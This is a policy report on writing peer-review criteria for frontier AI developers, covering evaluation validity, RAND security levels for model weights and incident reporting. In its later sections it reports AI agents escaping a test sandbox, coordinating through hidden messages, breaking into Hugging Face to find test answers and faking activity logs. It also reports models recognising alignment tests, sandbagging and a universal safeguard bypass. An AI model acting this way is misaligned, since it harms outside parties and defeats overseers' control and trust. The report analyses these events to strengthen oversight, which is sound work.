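SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, after experienced engineers had checked it, with three people reviewing every problem. Before the release, OpenAI knew that the original benchmark had tests so specific that they rejected correct solutions, and it tried to remove those tests. SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability, and OpenAI used it to track model autonomy under its safety framework.

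OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that an older OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. One test looked for a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

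OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole set. But 82 flawed problems are already 16 percent of the 500, so an honest and perfect programmer might score only about 84 percent. The best published score was then 80.9 percent, so the companies competing on the test may have had only about three points left to gain.

Other flaws pushed scores up. All three models OpenAI checked, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, presumably because this material was in their training data. A reviewer who knew only the score couldn't have told whether it was too high or too low.

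Models can also get credit by using shortcuts that the test's makers didn't intend. OpenAI's playbook gives the example of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours on software tasks. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people read through the model's apparent successes and threw out those that relied on shortcuts. Evaluators agree that someone should read a sample of the transcripts, the full records of what a model did, but how strictly to disqualify a success is more a matter of judgement.

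AISI and OpenAI also count attempts differently. AISI reports the average success rate of a single attempt, while OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds on each of its own simulated networks at least once in 16 attempts. If a model succeeds in 20 percent of single attempts and each attempt is independent, it has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 (1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 0.97). The 97 percent figure may be more relevant for a criminal who can keep trying, and the 20 percent figure for an attacker who would be caught after the first failure. A threshold is hard to interpret unless the developer says which number it applies to.

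### The threshold

A developer might have 50 hacking tasks and a rule that any model able to pass half of them needs extra protection. If a new model passes 20, or 40 percent, it scores under the limit. But the 50 tasks are only a sample of those the developer could have chosen, and another sample would give a slightly different score.

The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks the model passed and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 40 percent on 50 tasks, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 14 percentage points. The interval runs from 26 to 54 percent, so the developer can't rule out that the model would pass at least half of such tasks in general.

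Whether the model passes depends on how the developer worded the rule. If only the score has to be below 50 percent, the model passes. If the whole interval has to be below 50 percent, the model fails, and it would have needed to solve 18 or fewer of the 50 tasks to pass. With about 95 tasks, a score of 40 percent would have been low enough. Running the same 50 tasks again would show how much the model varies between attempts, but it wouldn't make the tasks more representative.

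Good practice in elicitation can make the uncertainty worse. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of ten governments' AI testing bodies, including those of Britain, the United States and the European Union, published joint advice titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks to adjust the setup and saving the rest for the final score. A developer with 50 tasks would have only 10 to 15 left for that score, and a model that passed 4 out of 10 would have an interval of very roughly 10 to 70 percent. The network describes this split as a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks matters more, but many realistic hacking tasks are expensive to build, and The Last Ones is a single task.

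Evaluators and the Frontier Model Forum agree that developers should report this kind of uncertainty, but evaluators have no agreed way to choose the threshold. Nobody has shown that attacks become much more likely when a model passes half of a set of tasks instead of a third.

Even a benchmark's maximum score can be misleading, because some of the tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 real software vulnerabilities that models have to exploit in a particular way. Its makers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of them can be exploited that way. If the true figure is 65 percent, a model that scores 50 percent has solved about three-quarters of the solvable tasks.

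A calculated interval doesn't account for these problems, because it assumes that the tasks are valid, the scoring is right and the developer drew out the model's full ability. It also becomes less useful when a model scores near the top of a test. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its set of shorter hacking exercises, which would take a human up to 12 hours. The tests could therefore show that both models were very capable but couldn't measure the limit of their ability. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI's warning against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

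### The decision

Most evaluators want developers to weigh a score alongside other evidence rather than let it settle the decision. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outside reviewers trace the whole argument from test results to release decision, looking for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Evaluators disagree about what should happen when the evidence conflicts, and about whether a model should ever be able to pass, as Hassabis eventually wants.

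Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is a good case because many people examined it afterwards. Some critics thought the company had exaggerated the danger, since GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable and its release had caused no catastrophe. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding weaknesses in software from building working attacks that exploit them.

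On building attacks, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Anthropic was therefore right that the improvement was large, though its exact size is uncertain.

Part of the earlier disagreement came from poor record-keeping. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier one was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to reveal the gap, which showed up on newer and harder benchmarks. A peer reviewer who visited in April could have run a respectable test properly and still found little difference between the models.

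Epoch AI couldn't settle how much better Mythos Preview was at finding software vulnerabilities. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but people were also searching much harder because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models. In curl, a widely used and unusually well-checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. No suitable benchmark existed to separate the model's ability from the effort people put into using it.

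A release decision also depends on the safeguards around a model, which need their own tests. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a single method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. Less determined testers might have missed it, which would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. A developer that wants to claim its model resists experts therefore needs to have experts attack it.

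### When a model recognises a test

AI models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. Bengio and colleagues say that models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, which has made testing before release less reliable. Some models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments. This is the most awkward problem for a developer relying on a low score to show that its model is safe.

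OpenAI's playbook describes an evaluation in which Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly. Apollo made it appear that high scores might block the model's release or lead to the removal of some of its abilities. In 52 percent of these samples, the model's written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0 percent of samples without that pressure.

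GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly anyway, scoring between 99.6 and 100 percent. So Apollo measured a large effect on recognition but almost none on performance. The 52 percent also comes from a situation that Apollo created to provoke the behaviour, so it shouldn't be applied to ordinary tests. On the other hand, a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure that. The international network advises reporting visible signs of recognition alongside the score, and a reviewer could check that this was done, but nobody can yet say how much to adjust a score when the signs appear.

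### What the guidance covers now

In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum called the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature" and saw little scientific consensus. It gave correspondingly general advice, recommending that evaluators consult specialists, try several wordings of each question, and test the whole product as well as the model. It also recommended publishing some test questions and keeping others private.

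The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 guidance on outside assessments is much more specific. It covers when assessors should repeat a company's tests, when they should review the design instead, and what documents they need for each. But the Forum found that the lack of technical standards made results hard to compare, and it described its members' practices as emerging. It also thought that few organisations could do the assessments. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy were similarly cautious a year later.

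OpenAI went further in May 2026, saying that an evaluator should report the claim under test, exactly which system it tested and with what tools, how much it spent, and how it looked for shortcuts, refusals, memorised answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. Most of this is easy to turn into criteria. OpenAI has some self-interest in the details, since it wants evaluators to run its models at least once through its own coding agent, Codex, but testing with a tool that customers already use is a reasonable minimum.

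OpenAI also admits that building strong setups remains an open research problem, and it doesn't address how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its abilities. The international network's advice is narrower still, covering existing automatic tests, mostly of ability. It leaves out how to build a test or interpret the results, and it refers readers elsewhere for tests of AI agents. The ten governments' bodies have therefore agreed most fully on the steps that come before deciding whether a model is dangerous.

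Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice have less choice about some of this. According to the International Network, the code requires evaluations to be valid within the test, valid in the outside world and reproducible. These are good aims but, like WANO's objectives, they need criteria to go with them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* points out that reporting habits also vary, partly because evaluators have different roles and interests.

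Tests can create risks of their own. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of hacking tests. Some hacking tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. A criterion that required stronger elicitation but not better containment could increase these risks.

### Two draft criteria

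A process criterion could draw on what the Forum, OpenAI and the international network already recommend:

Before testing a model, the developer records the threat, the ability it will measure and the results that would change its plans. It runs the test in a securely contained environment. It reports the score with the setup, budget and uncertainty, and says whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. Someone outside the testing team reads a sample of the transcripts.

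An outcome criterion could use the threshold from the worked example:

> If a developer releases a model without extra protection against hacking, the whole 95 percent interval for the model's score on the industry's network-attack test is below 50 percent.

Rival companies would probably accept most of the process criterion. Some of the agreement may come from the same few specialists advising every company. Companies might resist showing transcripts to outsiders, but the draft allows an independent employee to read them. Companies would find the outcome criterion much harder to accept. The industry has no common network-attack test, and companies that can't agree on a baseline for biological weapons are unlikely to agree quickly on 50 percent for hacking.

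Some evidence supports the validity of the process criterion, because its parts would catch errors that have already happened. Reading transcripts cut GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon by more than half, and if the budget were recorded, a reader could see that a 40-minute time horizon might really be 4 hours. The criterion wouldn't stop a developer from choosing poor tasks and documenting them well, but the drafters could reduce that risk by asking a specialist to review the tasks before testing starts. The validity of the outcome criterion is mostly unknown, since nobody has connected a particular score to a particular amount of harm.

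The outcome criterion looks more reliable, because two reviewers with the same results would calculate the same interval. But if one developer allowed 2.5 million tokens and another allowed 50 million, the criterion would reward the less thorough testing. To make results comparable between companies, the peer-review body would have to fix the budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the version of the model. Reviewers of the process criterion could agree more readily that a document exists than that the testing was thorough. The middling agreement among Bean and colleagues' reviewers suggests that process reviewers would need practice on the same cases.

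The process criterion should also last longer, because it names no benchmark or budget and would still apply after both had changed. OpenAI decided to abandon SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, which is less than the usual gap between INPO's visits to a plant. A network-attack test might last longer if the body kept the tasks private, but Mythos Preview has already reached the limits of some of AISI's private tests.

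The process criterion is therefore ready to try, but the outcome criterion isn't ready to decide whether a model is safe. A one-way version of the outcome criterion might be useful sooner. It would require extra protection for any model that scored above the threshold but wouldn't excuse a model that scored below it. Weak elicitation can hide an ability but can't create one, so a high score is better evidence than a low one, provided someone has checked the transcripts for shortcuts and the tasks for memorised answers. A developer could still avoid the extra protection by testing half-heartedly, so the rule would work only alongside the process criterion, with reviewers asking why testing stopped if the score was still rising.

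## Whether security can be reviewed against fixed levels

Security reviewers can hire skilled people to attack a company and see how far they get. They can also draw on decades of written standards, and since 2024 much of the AI industry has discussed security using a common scale of five levels. The scale is useful for saying which attackers a company should keep out. It is harder to use as a fixed list of measures, because experts disagree about what the upper levels require and AI is making attackers more capable.

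### What developers have to protect

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied the weights would need only enough computing power to run the model and some knowledge of its structure. Google DeepMind (2025) says that access to the weights also lets someone remove most of a model's safeguards.

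Training methods are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can remember a method and leave with it, whereas weights can take up terabytes. Developers also have to protect their internal systems and training data, since an attacker who tampers with the data could plant hidden behaviour in a model.

Securing a model's weights does not stop a rival from copying some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American agencies said in September that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

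### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. Each security level (SL) is the protection a company needs against one of those groups, and includes all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, access logs, basic staff training |
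| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights while the model runs, four layers |
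| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

To assign security measures to levels, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. Experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each group of attackers was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. RAND placed the defence against each method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, then adjusted the lists after further discussion. The levels therefore depend on what experts thought attackers could do in 2024.

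The hardware limit on connection speed at SL4 is an example of a measure designed for AI. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of model weights over a connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. If the hardware allowed only one megabit per second, copying them would take about six months, and someone would probably notice. That connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought companies could use them without much inconvenience, while others considered them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

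The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over the details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best hackers. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time and described its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

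### How others have used the scale

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, has begun turning the top level into a standard. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Model weights would be kept in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Only approved code could run there. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse the draft.

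The draft mainly covers what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and that nobody can reliably detect training data doctored by a skilled attacker. If long-distance connections prove too easy to attack, companies might have to carry large files between data centres on physical drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

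A later RAND report extends the approach to training methods, with five levels of its own. It describes the protection each level would involve but does not recommend a level for companies to choose. Methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a reviewer would find them much harder to track than weights.

Google's latest framework adds a "Security Level 2+" to RAND's scale. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes it as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Those are roughly the attackers RAND assigned to SL3. Google presumably avoided the SL3 label because the new level doesn't include every SL3 measure. A company may have good reasons to define an intermediate level, but if several companies do this, they will no longer share a common scale.

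### What existing standards cover

ISO 27001 is the best-known international standard for information security. An accredited auditor certifies that a company has a working system for assessing its security risks, choosing protections and checking that they work. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a certificate for a chatbot service may not cover the computers used to train the next model.

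The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed lists of security measures but doesn't certify companies against them. The Defense Department's CMMC programme assesses contractors against one NIST list, SP 800-171, and the federal FedRAMP programme assesses cloud services for government use against a longer one, SP 800-53. RAND's security levels draw on both programmes' standards. SL3 requires the measures in SP 800-171 or their equivalent, and SL4 requires compliance with FedRAMP's "High" standard. A peer-review body could accept existing certificates as evidence for many basic measures and use its visits to check what those certificates don't cover.

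Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as additions and changes to SP 800-53, so it is a useful guide to the gaps in that document. The draft adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, screening of outside data for hidden attacks, and protection inside the specialised chips that run AI models. Some of these measures aren't yet on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and chip makers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks.

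General standards also focus on who may open a file. Most people who work with a model need to run it but not read its weights, so a developer can block nearly all copying of the weights without stopping their work. An ordinary security audit might not check whether the developer has done this.

### What developers promise and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing protections, and GovAI points out that the policy didn't lower any of them. In it, Anthropic says the industry would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. However, Anthropic won't commit to following that recommendation unilaterally. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and run ambitious security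 research projects, and it says the projects had started by April.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for particular dangerous abilities, but Google can also accept a model if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate. One possible reason is that the security matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company used that reason, they could all pass with the same weak security.

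Government proposals are less specific. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require companies to protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. It proposes a yearly outside audit but doesn't name a security level for the auditor to check against. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, would set minimum federal standards in five areas of risk, which don't include theft of weights.

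Outsiders have published little about whether companies meet any of these levels. The ISO 27001 certificates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold for some of their services don't show which attackers the companies could stop. Google says it uses penetration testing but doesn't say in its framework how often the testers succeed. Anthropic plans outside reviews of its risk reports, but a reviewer could read a convincing account of its security without testing any of it.

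Outside estimates are therefore mostly informed guesses. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force noted that companies don't publicly state their level, and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, a practice that would fail SL2. A later post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, argued that companies either didn't claim to be secure against hacker groups or made doubtful claims that they were. More recently, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

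The same article describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. They could apparently use the model, which is different from stealing its weights, so a company could pass a strict review of its weight security and still have a breach of this kind.

### Why security is the easiest area to write down

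Security has the most settled methods of the four areas an AI peer review would cover. Reviewers can draw on the established profession of penetration testing, which Brundage and colleagues describe, and many testers will have worked in banks, cloud companies or government. RAND's experts varied little in their views of ordinary digital attacks and agreed strongly that companies need modern, well-run security systems as a foundation. A drafter could turn most of the SL1 and SL2 measures into criteria within weeks.

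Reviewers can also check many of the measures directly, such as by testing whether a former employee's account still works or whether someone can approve their own request. Although a failed break-in, like a low score on a hacking test, is only limited evidence of safety, a successful one is clear evidence of a problem and usually shows the company what to fix.

Scoring a company by the number of security measures it has would work poorly, though. RAND stresses that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company could encrypt its model weights, guard its data centre and train its staff, and still lose the weights because someone left an extra copy on a poorly protected server. Judging each area as a whole, as INPO does, would work better. Some security rules, such as compulsory password changes, have also outlived their usefulness.

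### How AI changes the threat

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's AI model Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working attacks that used these flaws without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

Flaws can also be found faster than they can be fixed. Someone has to write and test each fix, and every company that uses the software then has to install it. A maintainer who receives hundreds of reports at once has to leave some until later.

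This makes a criterion on software updates hard to write. RAND asks for "moderately frequent" updates at SL1, "frequent" ones at SL2 and "very frequent" ones at SL3, and two reviewers could easily interpret these terms differently. A deadline of 14 days for serious flaws would be clearer, but it might be too slow for a flaw that AI can turn into a working attack in hours, and impossible to meet for a company facing thousands of flaws at once. A better criterion would require the company to first fix the flaws that could help an attacker reach the weights. RAND's main advice for SL3 is to reduce the amount of software that can access the weights, which remains useful however quickly people find flaws in the rest.

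Sources disagree about how suddenly the threat has changed. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) argues that the newest models' ability to find vulnerabilities follows a long-term trend. It supports its broader case partly with scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI has abandoned. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview ahead of trend, but at building attacks rather than finding vulnerabilities. A drafter doesn't need to settle the disagreement, because even a steady trend makes old defences inadequate.

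RAND's levels are particularly exposed to this because RAND defined each one by the kind of attacker it should stop. Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If a criminal gang can soon do what only an intelligence agency could do in 2024, a company that still has every SL3 measure on RAND's list will no longer have SL3 security.

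AI models can also be the attackers. In July, OpenAI's models left a test environment and hacked another AI company, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the models also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Thiergart and colleagues class a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft has no measures specifically for it.

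A peer-review body could keep the five types of attacker fixed and revise the measures at least once a year. It could now score companies on SL1, SL2 and the parts of SL3 that most experts accept. Reviewers could discuss SL4 and SL5 with a company's leaders, but scoring those levels would be premature while experts disagree about what would work.

### A draft criterion on access to weights

A criterion on who can reach the weights could read:

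> The developer keeps an up-to-date list of every person, program and AI agent that can read, copy or change the weights of its most capable models, with a reason for each. Nobody on the list can copy the weights out of the protected system without a second person's approval. At least once a year, people outside the security team try to get a copy without permission, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find.

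The review team would start by comparing the list with the permissions in the computer systems, since the two often diverge. It would pick a dozen names and ask their managers why each person needs access, then check whether anyone who left or changed jobs in the past few months could still get in. It would check contractors and cloud providers as closely as employees. The team would also search for copies missing from the list, especially in backups, research systems and old test projects. It could ask a senior engineer to try to copy a harmless dummy file out of the system without help, and observe the result.

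The reviewers would be a security risk, because their notes would describe how to reach the model weights and some reviewers would work for competitors. They should probably read the most sensitive records on site and leave their notes there.

Most security specialists would accept this criterion because it doesn't set a maximum number of people. Leaving out a maximum avoids the disagreement among RAND's experts, but it also means a company could list 2,000 people with a plausible reason for each. If reviewers recorded how many people each company listed, the body could see after a round of visits whether a limit was practical.

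There is a good case that the criterion is valid. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger, and RAND treats keeping weights in a few controlled places as a precondition for many other protections. The criterion would do nothing about distillation and little about stolen training methods, so a company would need separate criteria for those.

Two teams should usually agree on whether the list matches the permissions and whether one person can copy the weights. They might disagree about whether someone's reason for access is good enough, and one team might find a forgotten copy that the other missed. A standard search procedure would help teams avoid missing copies.

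The wording should last for several years because it doesn't name a product or type of attack. It may first become hard to apply with AI agents. A company running thousands of short-lived agents couldn't explain each one separately, so it would have to list the types of agent and the permissions each type receives. Reviewers would have to check that no agent could grant itself more permissions.

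## Whether incident response has enough experience behind it

Companies have learned much of what they know about computer security from break-ins at other companies. AI developers have far less experience to draw on when their own models cause an incident, and most of the detailed public accounts date from the summer of 2026. Those accounts are enough to support criteria on who may stop a model, how soon to tell the people affected and which records to keep, but not yet an agreed scale of severity or a dependable way of finding causes.

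### A warning that didn't travel

Incident response has six main steps. Someone detects a problem and classifies it, deciding how serious it is and who should deal with it. The company then contains the damage, for example by shutting a model down, and reports the incident to the outsiders who need to know. Afterwards it investigates the cause and shares the lesson with others who might have the same problem. Without that last step, competitors could repeat the accident even if the company did the first five well.

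Something similar happened in the nuclear industry. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the reactor began losing coolant. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, rose even though the pressure fell. The operators apparently relied on the rising level and wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. According to the introduction to Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a memoir by the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse, the event began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island.

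The crew at Davis-Besse closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the plant was running at only 9 percent power, so there were no serious consequences. Eighteen months later, Three Mile Island's second reactor was at about full power when its valve stuck open, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. That valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

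Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, and the NRC had each investigated the Davis-Besse incident. But the President's Commission found that both had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such incidents. The operators at Three Mile Island never received those instructions.

INPO supplies the missing step by issuing event reports with recommendations, which its reviewers follow up on site. Under today's rules, INPO would probably have heard about Davis-Besse within days. It might have recommended that crews never cut back emergency cooling because of the pressurizer level alone, and a reviewer could then have watched a crew handle a stuck valve in a simulator. Such recommendations let reviewers check for problems that have already happened somewhere.

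### What the law counts as an incident

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds. Two count only if someone dies or is injured: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

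The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four kinds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's code of practice sets its deadlines by type of harm, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
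|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a catastrophe; dangerous deception of the developer | The same | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| First report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
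| Follow-up | The developer may amend its report | The same | Updates every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

Most of these categories require that harm has already happened. An AI equivalent of Davis-Besse, a dangerous failure that hurt nobody, would fall outside the first three kinds in California and New York. The European list is wider because it includes security breaches. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* mentions theft of weights and cyberattacks as examples.

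Other developers would also learn very little from the American reports. A developer has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and each state will publish only anonymised totals and summaries. California's first publication is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's in 2028. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists nothing filed so far, so there is no public count of incident reports received, and the number may be zero.

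### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with their safeguards reduced. It ran many copies as agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The agents found ways to leave each other messages and get online, and some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

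OpenAI first accepted responsibility on 21 July. Its fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), followed on 26 August with a technical report. Together with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the messages and agents reaching the internet without permission |
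| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, later rebuilds the affected system and resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an unknown AI model and told law enforcement |
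| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face had contained the attack and told the public before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but other staff had seen signs of trouble about eight weeks earlier. The leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI had much the same problem as the nuclear industry in 1977, except that the warning only had to pass between teams in one company.

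OpenAI concluded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It normally used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Impossible tasks may also have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

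METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a separate investigation on the same day. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents had come across the messages and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days, starting on 26 June, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it responded. They therefore couldn't examine why people who saw the warnings in May and June didn't stop the tests, which is what a peer reviewer would most want to know.

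### Whether anyone had to report it

At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had tentatively reached the same conclusion in July. Nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the test hadn't been designed to provoke this behaviour, but they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The hardest part of applying the category was showing that an attack with so little direct harm meant a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

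The finding about faked logs came out 16 days after the hearing and strengthens the case that the incident involved deception. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which is some evidence that it meets the last part of the definition. Two competent lawyers could still disagree about whether the incident meets the definition, so reviewers using the same wording would be unlikely to reach consistent findings. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better, although lawyers might disagree about how it applies to an unreleased model.

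Other proposals would more clearly have excluded the incident. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law proposed mandatory reports only for incidents involving deployed models, but an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Two members of Congress cited the break-in as a reason for the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only on events outside structured testing, and the break-in happened during a test. By August, OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

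### What Anthropic found afterwards

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield say in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody detected the break-ins at the time. They point out that the public knows about these cases only because the AI companies chose to disclose them. They want compulsory outside verification, so the example suits their argument, but the point seems right.

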